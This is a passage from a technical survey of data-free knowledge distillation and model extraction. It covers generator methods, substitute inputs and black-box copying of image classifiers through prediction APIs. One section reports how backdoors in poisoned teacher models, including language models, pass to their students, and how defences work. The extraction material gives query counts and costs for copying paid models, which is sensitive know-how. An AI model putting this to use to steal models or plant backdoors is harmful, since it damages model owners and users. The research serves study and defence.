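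Across six pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, the data-free student did better than a student distilled from 200 real images per class in three and worse in three, so the generator was about as useful as 2,000 real images. The student in the best pair reached 89.71 per cent accuracy. Micaelli and Storkey acknowledge that their 17-point lead over Nayak and colleagues' data impressions is partly due to more efficient network designs.

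They also tested how well the models matched near the boundaries between classes. They took real test images on which student and teacher agreed, and altered each one in 100 steps to move the student's answer to another class. At every step they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the new class. The average gap was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for students distilled from real data. For those students, the teacher's answer often stayed the same when the student's changed.

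Micaelli and Storkey call this particularly surprising, because the other students had trained on real images, which the test also used. But their generator had concentrated on inputs near the student's boundaries throughout training, and ordinary photographs mostly lie further away. The test also follows only the student's boundaries, so it could miss boundaries that only the teacher has. Still, it helps distinguish accuracy from fidelity to the teacher. On SVHN, the student distilled from real data was more accurate, but the data-free student would be more useful for preparing attacks on the teacher.

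### Do the inputs need to be realistic?

The generated images begin as coarse textures. After about a tenth of the training run, most are high-frequency patterns that mean little to a person. The generator could drift toward the many possible inputs that look nothing like photographs, where the teacher's answers may be irrelevant to the task it was trained for.

Micaelli and Storkey reply that these answers are relevant. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST, a simple student reached 90 per cent accuracy by matching a teacher on random noise. On CIFAR-10, networks put most uniform noise in the same class, which suggests that fewer boundaries lie far from real images and so the generator has less disagreement to exploit there. But both results are for pure noise, and the generator can produce many other unrealistic inputs. MNIST is also too easy to settle the question. The student's accuracy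 on real photographs is better evidence, because training on useless inputs could not have produced it. The student still scored seven points lower than one trained on real data, and some of that gap may come from steps spent on irrelevant images.

A related worry is that the generator may produce adversarial examples, images that look almost identical but that the teacher puts in different classes. Micaelli and Storkey observe that it does, but they cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the faint patterns behind adversarial examples are enough to train a classifier that works on real images. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered real photographs, whereas the generator starts with none, so their finding supports only by analogy the idea that a student can learn from the generator's images. If the student does learn from such patterns, it probably picks up the teacher's weaknesses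 along with its skills, which would fit the close match between student and teacher near the boundaries.

### The teacher as a fixed judge

Also in 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed DAFL, in which the teacher alone determines what counts as a good image. DAFL adapts generative adversarial networks, where a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The teacher, with its weights fixed, replaces that second network. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and Wang, 2023) describes two parts of the method. The generator should produce images that the teacher assigns almost entirely to one class, and an entropy term keeps the classes balanced across a batch. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs on these images.

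DAFL trains its generator on an objective that doesn't depend on the student, so once the generator can produce a few convincing images per class, nothing pushes it towards images that the student still gets wrong. Images that the teacher classifies confidently also contain little information about the boundaries between classes, which is why they worked badly for Nayak and colleagues.

Neither design is more accurate in every published comparison. *CAE-DFKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-100 results for both, taken from earlier papers. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, DAFL reached 74.47 per cent accuracy and adversarial belief matching 67.74. With a WRN-40-2 teacher and a WRN-16-1 student, adversarial belief matching did better, at 36.60 per cent to DAFL's 22.50. The same student reached 65.31 per cent when trained on real images, so neither method could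 reliably handle a hundred classes.

Many later generators combine the two designs. Zhang and colleagues' loss has a label term, a disagreement term and a term for the batch-normalisation statistics. Shin and Choi, who documented the sudden failures with some well-trained teachers, say the label term is partly responsible because it makes the images less varied. They drop this term and use the teacher only to filter out bad images after generation.

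### Repetition, forgetting and when to stop

Generators often produce nearly the same image repeatedly, which is called mode collapse or sample collapse. Shao and colleagues attribute it to training on the teacher's last layer alone, since a few images can satisfy a goal that concerns only the output. The first remedy they survey is matching the batch-normalisation statistics, which pushes each batch towards the spread of activations that real images produced. DFQ added this matching to the adversarial loop. CMI also kept a bank of past images and used contrastive learning to reward each new image for being easy to tell apart from those in the bank.

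Other methods change the generator's input. Shao and colleagues give it a class label as well as random numbers, so that it can't ignore a class. NAYER gives it a language model's numerical representation of the class name, and periodically resets the generator to random weights. On CIFAR-100, with the pair WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-1, adversarial belief matching reached 36.60 per cent accuracy, DFQ 51.27, CMI 57.91 and NAYER 62.23.

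Zhang and colleagues also start from class names, but add noise from four distributions to each one. When they replaced the names with class numbers ("a photo of" followed by the index), the students lost only 0.3 to 0.6 points on a scene-labelling task. The method may therefore work on a downloaded model whose outputs have no names, although the test didn't cover UniDFKD's longer captions.

Even generators that produce varied images produce better ones for some classes than for others. In *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that halfway through training on CIFAR-10, the images for "bird" and "frog" were fairly clear while those for weaker classes were still abstract noise. They attribute this to the teacher, whose accuracy differs between classes, and to generators that rely on a narrow range of spatial frequencies. Their method, CSWL, randomly rescales the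 frequencies in the generator's features and mixes them between classes. The gains were small. On CIFAR-100, this raised a student's accuracy from 71.41 to 71.83 per cent, and a further term that stabilises the generator raised it to 72.16.

A student that trains only on the generator's latest images can also forget what it learned earlier, because the generator keeps moving to new kinds of images. The simplest remedy is to store old images and mix them into later batches. Binici and colleagues instead trained a second generative model to reproduce earlier images, which avoids storing them. Another method, momentum adversarial distillation, keeps a slowly changing average of the generator's past weights and trains the student on images from both the current generator and the averaged one.

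Zhang and colleagues list results for all three methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, on which the teacher scored 66.44 per cent. An early method with a memory bank scored 47.96 per cent, Binici and colleagues' replay 49.94 and the averaged generator 62.32. CMI, which also keeps a memory bank, scored 64.01, so how well a bank works depends heavily on the quality of the images stored in it.

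Forgetting makes it more important to stop training at the right time, because accuracy may peak early and a copier without real images can't detect the peak. One solution is to fix the length of training in advance. Micaelli and Storkey used as many rounds as the teacher's own training had taken steps, and reduced the learning rate on a set schedule. The remedies for forgetting also help, since a student that doesn't get worse can safely train for longer than it needs to. With either solution, the copier still doesn't know how accurate the finished student is.

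### Where the best methods stand

The table compares CAE-DFKD, from Zhang and colleagues, with CSWL. The column for real images gives the student's accuracy after ordinary training with true labels.

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student, real images | CAE-DFKD (2025) | CSWL (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | about 78% | 77.10% | 77.83% | 77.70% |
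| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 → ResNet-18 | 71.32% | 77.10% | 72.36% | 72.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 75.83% | 72.19% | 72.23% | 72.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | 75.83% | 65.31% | 62.73% | 63.75% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 75.45% | 75.45% | 69.33% | 69.34% |

On CIFAR-100, most of these students score within a few points of the same networks trained on real images, and two of CAE-DFKD's score slightly higher. Those two results don't establish that synthetic images are better than photographs, because the data-free students learned from soft labels, while the comparison students had only true labels. Neither paper includes a student distilled from real images. A weak teacher can hold its student back. In the VGG-11 row, the student slightly outperforms its teacher but scores about five points below the same network trained on the real data.

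On ImageNet the gap is six points. Both papers list DeepInversion, the 2019 method that searches for images directly, at 68.00 per cent. That figure comes from Yin and colleagues' shorter run, and their longer one reached 73.8 per cent with a slightly better teacher. Generators have therefore not clearly overtaken DeepInversion in accuracy.

Copying a network with these generators takes somewhat less computing time. Lyu and colleagues needed 22.5 hours on one A100 GPU to copy a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 31.2 hours for DeepInversion. A 2022 method by Fang and colleagues is much faster because it starts each new image from features it has already learned, but its student reached only 57.37 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

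Li and colleagues (2024) varied their synthetic images by using a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on a large collection of pictures. This method still relies indirectly on real photographs, and it may be of little use if the teacher's subject is rare in that collection. It would not count as data-free under He and colleagues' rule against ready-made image generators.

Methods in this family still rely heavily on the batch normalisation statistics stored in the teacher. In He and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, NAYER trained a vision transformer to 66.54 per cent accuracy from a ResNet-34 teacher, which has batch normalisation. With a more accurate ConvNeXt teacher, which has none, the same student reached only 11.74 per cent. UniDFKD reached 68.36 per cent with the ConvNeXt teacher. This line of research began with disagreement, but some of its strongest recent methods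 rely on other signals to make images, and the generator losses given for UniDFKD and CSWL contain no disagreement term.

Matching accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a student has learned equally useful features. Zhang and colleagues took students distilled on CIFAR-100 and trained them further to label the parts of indoor scenes. NAYER's student scored 31.82 on the usual overlap measure, below the 34.09 of a student that had learned from real images. In a similar test, Lyu and colleagues found the opposite, with NAYER's student at 38.70 and the real-data student at 34.21. The two groups share several members, and neither result is strong evidence until someone explains the difference.

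### Backdoors from a poisoned teacher

Someone who distils a downloaded model has to trust whoever trained it, because the model may contain a backdoor. This is a hidden rule that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. The attacker usually plants it by adding the trigger to some of the training images and labelling them with the chosen class. A data-free student never trains on those images, but that doesn't necessarily protect it.

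Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, found that data-free distillation often passes a teacher's backdoors on to the student. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 teachers and copied each teacher in four ways. Distillation from 10,000 clean images passed on none of the backdoors. Adversarial belief matching, CMI and a method that uses patches of a single unrelated picture each passed on between three and eight of them, with success rates above 90 per cent.

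The table gives the share of triggered test images that received the attacker's answer. All the data-free students in the table were trained with adversarial belief matching.

| Trigger | Teacher | Data-free student | Data-free student with defence | Student from clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 22.5% | 11.1% |
| 8-by-8 square | 99.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% | 17.8% |
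| Faint stripes (Sig) | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adversarial loop helps explain why backdoors transfer. The student starts without the backdoor, so adding the trigger to an image changes the teacher's answer but not the student's. The generator is rewarded for producing large disagreements like this one, and the student learns to remove them by copying the backdoor. But backdoors also transferred through patches of an unrelated picture, without a generator. The teacher's soft labels on trigger-free images can evidently be enough to transfer a backdoor.

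Not every backdoor transfers from teacher to student. Hong, Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image transfer badly, though their watermark trigger is also spread out and transferred well. The corner-grid trigger transferred from a deeper teacher, WRN-40-2, only 4.6 per cent of the time.

The defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, works in two stages. During distillation, it shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers and compares the predictions with and without shuffling. Shuffling usually ruins the prediction for a normal image, but a trigger depends on so few channels that its effect often survives, so the method penalises images whose predicted class stays the same. Late in training, it searches for a single small pattern that changes the student's predictions on most images and trains the student to ignore it. The defence lowered accuracy on clean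 images by 4 to 6 points in the four cases above, and by 20 points with the single-picture method and the watermark trigger.

An attacker can make the transfer more likely by training the teacher to respond as differently as possible to clean and triggered images, as Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*. Because the training batches contain both kinds of image, the teacher's batch-normalisation statistics describe the mixture, and a generator that matches them drifts towards triggered images. The striped trigger, which had not transferred at all in the 2023 tests, succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time in students copied with DFQ. Some of the other success rates mean little, because the student had only 10 per cent accuracy and probably gave the attacker's answer to everything. The 2023 defence worked poorly against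 these teachers.

Hong, Chen and colleagues therefore filter the synthetic images by how easily a small adversarial change alters the teacher's answer. In their teachers, the normal classes lie close to decision boundaries, while triggered images lie far from any. The student learns only from images whose class changes easily, and an extra loss term pushes it away from the teacher's answers on the rest. In a test with NAYER and a trigger blended into the whole image, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 10.2 per cent and accuracy from 70.6 to 67.0 per cent. With the corner grid as the trigger, the success rate averaged 68.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the filter seems to have worked in some runs and failed in others.

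What a language model's student copies also depends on the inputs used for copying. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly do not reach students, probably because the triggers rarely occur in the texts used for distillation. Its own backdoors do transfer, but the attack assumes that the attacker can anticipate those texts. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studies students that write their own replies and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Its defence rewrites inputs that contain suspiciously rare words, compares the teacher's probabilities for the original and rewritten versions, and limits what the student learns where they differ. With this defence, students gave the attacker's chosen response much less often, and they rarely gave it on clean inputs.

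## Random noise, unrelated images and public data as substitute inputs

The methods described so far use the teacher to make images, which takes computing time and usually requires the teacher's weights. A copier could instead use existing inputs, or generate new ones with little computation, and record the teacher's outputs. This requires only those outputs, so in principle it also works with black-box access.

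### Noise and the problem of coverage

Random noise is the easiest input to generate. In a preliminary test by Micaelli and Storkey, a student trained on it reached 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST. However, their CIFAR-10 networks classified most of the noise as birds or frogs, so a student trained on those outputs would learn little about other classes, such as lorries or ships.

Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, tried to make noise a more effective input. They matched the mean and spread of its colours to those of the original dataset, sorted the images by the class the teacher predicted, and took equal numbers from each class that appeared, repeating images where there were too few. They also distorted and blended the images during training. A student trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 22 per cent on CIFAR-100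 and 5 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

They explain such results as a sampling problem. The student learns the teacher's function only where the inputs test it, so inputs that all fall into two classes reveal little about the boundaries between the others. If p_c is the share of inputs that the teacher assigns to class c, and there are C classes, their measure of coverage is

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c / ln C

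The normalized entropy of the teacher's labels is 1 when the teacher uses every class equally often and 0 when it always gives the same answer. If a teacher with ten classes labels half the noise images "bird" and half "frog", the value is ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. A copier can compute this without any true labels, so it is a useful check before training.

Photographs of aircraft scored 0.12 with a CIFAR-10 teacher, and the student trained on them reached 11 per cent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Frank and Davis then altered the same photographs slightly to push them back and forth across the teacher's class boundaries, and accuracy rose to 88 per cent. The pictures still showed aircraft, so their subject can't have been the main obstacle. However, altering them this way requires the teacher's gradients and is a mild form of synthesis.

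Equal numbers of images per class don't guarantee good coverage of each class. *Mosaicking to Distill* (Fang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) copied CIFAR-100 teachers using CIFAR-10 photographs. Balancing the classes by resampling lowered the average accuracy of five students from 62.7 to 59.4 per cent. Fang and colleagues think that most images in the scarce classes were oddities that had been misclassified, and that the students overfitted to them. Resampling can repeat one misclassified "tractor" image a hundred times, which balances the count but gives the student no new examples of the class.

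### Abstract patterns and a single photograph

Frank and Davis compared many kinds of substitute images, using up to 50,000 of each. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. Shaders are short graphics programs that draw abstract coloured textures, and the study used 1,089 of them.

| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Aircraft models | Satellite images |
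|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% | 89.62% | 98.60% |
| ImageNet, without the teacher's classes | 94.69% | 76.66% | 59.44% | 83.91% | 98.55% |
| Food photographs | 93.24% | 71.45% | 40.08% | 70.54% | 97.55% |
| Shader images | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% | 69.21% | 98.45% |
| Random coloured shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% | 40.71% | 98.05% |
| Noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% | 1.11% | 54.55% |

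A student trained on shader images almost perfectly copied a teacher that classifies satellite images, even though the two kinds of image look nothing alike. Shader images worked much less well for copying a teacher that identifies aircraft models, which differ only in small details. How finely the teacher divides its subject seems to matter more than how unusual the subject is.

Distortion was essential to these results. Without any distortion or blending, the shader student for CIFAR-10 reached only 31.84 per cent. In ordinary training, a heavily distorted picture may no longer match its label, but here the teacher answers for the distorted picture itself, so its answer is always the right target. However, training for 400 passes over 50,000 images, with new distortions each time, requires 20 million answers from the teacher. That is no problem for someone who holds the weights, but it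 could be very expensive through a paid interface.

Stronger teachers were harder to copy this way. A ConvNeXt teacher scored 89.19 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, but its student reached 37.50 per cent with shader images, compared with 77.11 per cent with the original data. Frank and Davis conclude that the choice of teacher affects how long the copying takes, not whether it can work. They base this on CIFAR-10 and pet breeds, where tripling the training time raised the accuracy of students copying vision-transformer teachers by over seven points. They didn't try longer training on Tiny-ImageNet, where the gap between shader images and the original data was about 40 points.

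In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) cut one large, busy photograph into many small crops, then rotated, sheared and recoloured them. During training they also pasted parts of crops into one another. The student started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's probabilities on these pieces. With a picture of animals and the same architecture for teacher and student, the student reached 94.14 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.80 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26 and 78.06 per cent with the full original datasets.

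The choice of picture affected the results. On CIFAR-100, a smaller student reached 66 per cent accuracy with the animals, 65 with a city street, 58 with a bridge, 40 with a Hubble telescope image and 20 with noise. Dense pictures contain more varied edges and textures, which probably lead the teacher to give a wider range of answers. The method also worked on sound. Using a five-minute clip from YouTube, a student learned to recognise spoken keywords with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with the teacher's 95.

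On ImageNet, a student trained on the city picture reached 69.0 per cent accuracy, half a point below its teacher, while one trained on noise reached 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing. The first result is remarkable because the student had never seen most of the thousand classes, but the student was also a much larger network than its teacher, a small ResNet-18. When both were ResNet-50s, accuracy was 55.5 per cent. Yin and colleagues reached 73.8 per cent with a similar pair by using inverted images.

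Asano and Saeed also report that crops of the city worked better than crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but that comparison used different teachers. With a ResNet-50 teacher throughout and 50 passes, the photographs worked better. Crops of the city gave 45.6 per cent, crops of the 1,000 photographs 50.9, and the 1,000 photographs used normally 62.5.

Later tests suggest that a single photograph has no special advantage. When Frank and Davis reran the method on CIFAR-100, the photograph of animals gave 71.01 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.86 for shader images and 76.24 for Tiny-ImageNet photographs. SpaceshipNet, a generator method, scored 73.40 per cent and took about 48 hours, while ordinary distillation took two hours.

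### Photographs of other things

In *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, Menghani and Ravi (2019) found that a student can learn from unlabelled images of a different kind from those the teacher was trained on. They proposed that a teacher's knowledge of how classes relate extends beyond its own dataset. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treated distillation as matching the student's function to the teacher's, for which any inputs could in principle be used. They gave the teacher and student identical crops, blended pairs of images together, and trained for far longer than usual.

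In one experiment, the teacher was a very large ResNet that recognised 37 breeds of cat and dog, and the student was a ResNet-50. When trained only on photographs of food, the student identified the breeds with roughly 30 per cent accuracy, about ten times the rate of guessing. With ImageNet photographs, which include many animals, it came close to the accuracy it reached with real pet photographs, though it sometimes needed extra-long training.

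Frank and Davis suspect that the food photographs did badly because the teacher assigned them to too few breeds. Their own student reached 61 per cent on pets with class-balanced food photographs. But with stronger teachers, the same approach gave 38 per cent for a ConvNeXt and 15 per cent for a vision transformer. The strength of Beyer and colleagues' teacher may therefore explain their low figure just as well as poor balance does.

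The way a copier picks images can matter as much as where they come from. Fang and colleagues copied a CIFAR-100 teacher with ordinary distillation and reached 73.55 per cent accuracy with CIFAR-10 photographs, 50.89 with ImageNet, 43.49 with pictures of places and 31.55 with house numbers. Selection may explain part of this drop, because they kept only the ImageNet and places pictures that left the teacher unsure, to exclude anything resembling CIFAR-100. Frank and Davis excluded the overlapping ImageNet classes by name instead, and their student reached 76.66 per cent, though with a different teacher and heavier blending.

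### Public photographs against synthetic images

The most useful comparison with synthesis is in Yin and colleagues' own paper on DeepInversion. They trained new ResNet-50s on four sources of images, with 90 passes through each.

| Source of images | Number of images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| MS COCO, photographs of everyday scenes | 127,000 | 72.3% |
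| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| BigGAN, an image generator | 215,000 | 64.0% |

The COCO photographs beat the inverted images by four points, although there were fewer of them and they took no computing time to make. BigGAN's images came last, even though it was trained on ImageNet itself. The longer run, in which inverted images reached 73.8 per cent, was not repeated with COCO. Someone copying a teacher that recognises everyday objects should therefore try public photographs before synthesising any.

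A small public dataset may not be enough. When Yin and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 that had lost half its filters, its accuracy recovered to 66.0 per cent with COCO and 60.7 per cent with synthetic images, but only 54.4 per cent with PASCAL VOC, a public set of 9,900 photographs.

### Selecting and extending a collection

Recent methods try to train better students with fewer public images. Fang and colleagues' method, MosaicKD, trains a generator whose images must resemble the public photographs only in small patches, such as areas of fur or bark. The generator can arrange these patches freely, and it is rewarded for images that the teacher classifies confidently but for which the student's output differs from the teacher's. This raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.49 to 74.70 per cent when the public images showed places, and from 31.55 to 47.18 per cent when they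 showed house numbers.

In *Hybrid Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Chen and Gong (2024) copied a CIFAR-10 teacher using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, where earlier methods had collected 600,000. They trained an image generator on the 5,000 pictures, using the teacher's internal features to keep the generator from memorising them and the teacher's answers to balance the classes. The student, trained on both the collected and generated pictures, reached 94.74 per cent accuracy, one point below its teacher. With the same 5,000 pictures, two earlier collection methods, DFND and KD³, reached 48.82 and 65.70 per cent. Tang and colleagues' method requires the teacher's weights because the student reuses the teacher's last layer.

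Segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture, requires photographs of whole scenes. In *Seeing the Whole Picture*, Sun and Wu (2025) choose existing photographs whose activations best match the teacher's stored batch-normalisation statistics. The tests below used NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| How the photographs were chosen | From ImageNet | From COCO |
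|---|---|---|
| Highest teacher confidence | 0.161 | 0.388 |
| At random | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Closest match to stored statistics | 0.474 | 0.483 |

Choosing photographs by the teacher's confidence was worse than choosing them at random. The teacher often makes confident predictions on simple pictures that share a texture with its training data but contain no real scene. A student trained on 20,000 selected COCO photographs, starting with the closest matches, scored 0.506, just below the teacher's 0.519. A student distilled from the original images scored only 0.380, probably because NYUv2 has fewer than 1,500 labelled pictures. Sun and Wu say that even random COCO photographs beat the best earlier methods, but their comparison omits MosaicKD, which had scored 0.454 in 2021.

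### Where substitutes fail

Substitute inputs are most clearly weak at teaching fine distinctions. Fang and colleagues used pictures of places to copy teacher models that recognised 200 bird species or 120 dog breeds. Ordinary distillation gave 11 and 10 per cent accuracy, and MosaicKD raised this to 26 and 28 per cent, but the same students reached 41 and 49 per cent when trained on real data. Pictures of places probably contain few of the details that distinguish similar species or breeds.

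Tang and colleagues took their substitute pictures of skin lesions from another public archive of skin lesions. With a small collection, the student reached 77.08 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.18 for its teacher. Micaelli and Storkey's warning that medical data is hard to imitate could still apply to rare diseases, for which a copier may find no such archive. Overall accuracy can also hide failures on the rarest lesions.

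Large numbers of unusual classes cause a similar difficulty. JFT-300 has more than 18,000 classes, so a set of 50,000 substitute pictures would contain fewer than three per class even if the teacher assigned them evenly.

An owner can also train a teacher to give useless answers on unfamiliar data. Hong, Chen and colleagues tested such a teacher, which was 90.8 per cent accurate on its own task, CIFAR-10. A student distilled from it on STL, another collection of photographs of everyday objects, reached 10.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, while one distilled on real CIFAR-10 images reached 80.4 per cent. The teacher scored 10.4 per cent on STL, about what it would get by giving every picture the same answer. If it was doing that, a copier who used the coverage measure would notice the problem before training a student.

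## Copying a model from its numerical outputs or labels alone

When an owner keeps the weights private, a copier can only send inputs and read the answers. The owner may charge for these queries or notice an unusual number of them, so the number of queries a copying method needs matters as well as its computing time.

### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

A few dozen queries can be enough to copy a simple model completely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which all the prediction services they reviewed supported. The model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds an offset β, and turns the total into a probability:

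p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The copier chooses the input x and reads the output p, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others.

Suppose a logistic regression model takes two numbers, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias β. For the input (0, 0) it returns 0.269, and ln(0.269/0.731) is −1, so β is −1. For (1, 0) it returns 0.731, which gives w₁ + β = 1 and therefore w₁ = 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.182, which gives w₂ + β = −1.5 and therefore w₂ = −0.5. The copier can now calculate the output for any other input, such as 0.622 for (1, 1), without querying the model again.

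Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to do this on real and synthetic datasets, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, copying the largest of these models would have cost about six cents, regardless of how much data the owner had collected to train it.

If the model has a hidden layer, the equations can't be solved directly, so the copier trains a network on the model's answers by gradient descent, which amounts to distillation. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 random queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17 per cent of test data, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96 per cent. Decision trees need another approach because their outputs change in jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to recognise which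 branch an input had followed, then varied one input value at a time to find the limits of that branch. Copying two trees on a commercial service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

### Estimating the missing gradients

Random inputs are much less useful against larger image networks. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) queried their teachers with uniform noise. The student reached 78 per cent accuracy on SVHN but only 19 per cent on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, and it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. They therefore adapted the adversarial generators of Micaelli and Storkey to a teacher that returns only probabilities. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) did the same independently in *Data-Free Model Extraction*.

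Without the teacher's gradients, the copier can't calculate exactly how the disagreement L between the two models responds to each pixel, which the generator needs to know. Both groups estimate this response by trial. They query the teacher with an image x, move the image a tiny step ε in a random direction u, query again, and see how much L has changed. With m random directions, the estimate is

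ĝ = (1/m) · Σₖ d · [L(x + εuₖ) − L(x)] / ε · uₖ

where d is the number of values in the image. If a step of 0.001 raises the disagreement from 0.500 to 0.502, the slope in that direction is 2, and the generator should move its image that way. If the disagreement falls, the generator should move the image the opposite way.

Both groups estimate the gradient for the image rather than for the generator's weights, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the generator has millions of weights. The copier owns the generator, so they can then use ordinary backpropagation to work out how to change its weights to produce the desired image.

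Each image in a generator step takes m + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each of the m directions. Truong and colleagues used one direction and batches of 256 images, so a generator step took 512 queries. The five student steps that followed took another 1,280, for a total of 1,792 per round. Their budget of 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 therefore allowed about 11,000 rounds. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions and batches of 128, which comes to 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries per round.

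| Method | Dataset | Teacher | Student | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 82.9% | 30 million |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | SVHN | 95.25% | 94.32% | 30 million |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% | 30 million |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 30 million |
| Truong and colleagues | SVHN | 96.2% | 95.2% | 2 million |
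| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 20 million |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 89.9% | 30 million |

At 50 cents per thousand, 20 million queries would cost $10,000. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the query totals leave out those used for tuning, and they found that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings.

One random direction is enough, even though in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with an average cosine of about 0.014. The estimate always points the way that increases disagreement, and over thousands of steps this is enough to train the generator. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the student never passed 20 per cent accuracy. Without the reversals, they needed about 10 million queries to reach 85 per cent with one direction and 20 million with ten.

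Kariyappa and colleagues found instead that using a single direction lowered accuracy on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The two groups also disagree about how well MAZE works. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.85 per cent, but Truong and colleagues, who could not obtain the code, reached only 45.6 per cent with their own version of it. Nobody in this exchange confirmed the published figure, although a different method by Truong and colleagues reached the same level with the same number of queries.

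Part of the difference may come from the loss. Kariyappa and colleagues use the KL divergence, whose gradients fade as the student approaches the teacher. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7 to 88.1 per cent. This loss needs the teacher's logits, but the teacher returns probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes. The teachers' logits averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each logarithm recovers the logits.

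Other inputs can produce a better copy with the same number of queries. Frank and Davis's CIFAR-10 student reached 94.02 per cent after about 20 million queries with abstract shader images. Real images greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels and used MixMatch, a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. Their student reached 87.98 per cent after 250 queries. Most of Truong and colleagues' 20 million queries therefore seem to make up for the missing photographs rather than the missing weights.

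### Searching for images without a generator

Mukherjee and colleagues use the same kind of estimate in ZOPGA-KD, but they search for each image separately. The search starts from a smooth colour gradient and changes the pixels until the teacher gives a chosen class a probability of 0.999 or 2,000 steps have passed. Each step takes nine queries, one for the current image and eight for random directions, so a single image can require up to 18,000 queries.

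To get more from eight directions, the method draws each one on a grid of 4 by 4 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of independent values for a colour picture from 3,072 to 48. Once the teacher's confidence reaches 0.5, the method switches to a finer grid. The student then trains on the finished images for 200 passes. Each pass distorts the images differently, so the teacher has to be queried again every time.

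| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student | Images | Queries to make images | Queries in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.00% | 97.40% | 24,000 | 342 million | 4.8 million |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 90.32% | 80.06% | 48,000 | 755 million | 9.6 million |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 84.95% | 78.41% | 40,000 | 192 million | 8 million |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 95.31% | 87.97% | 40,000 | 36 million | 8 million |

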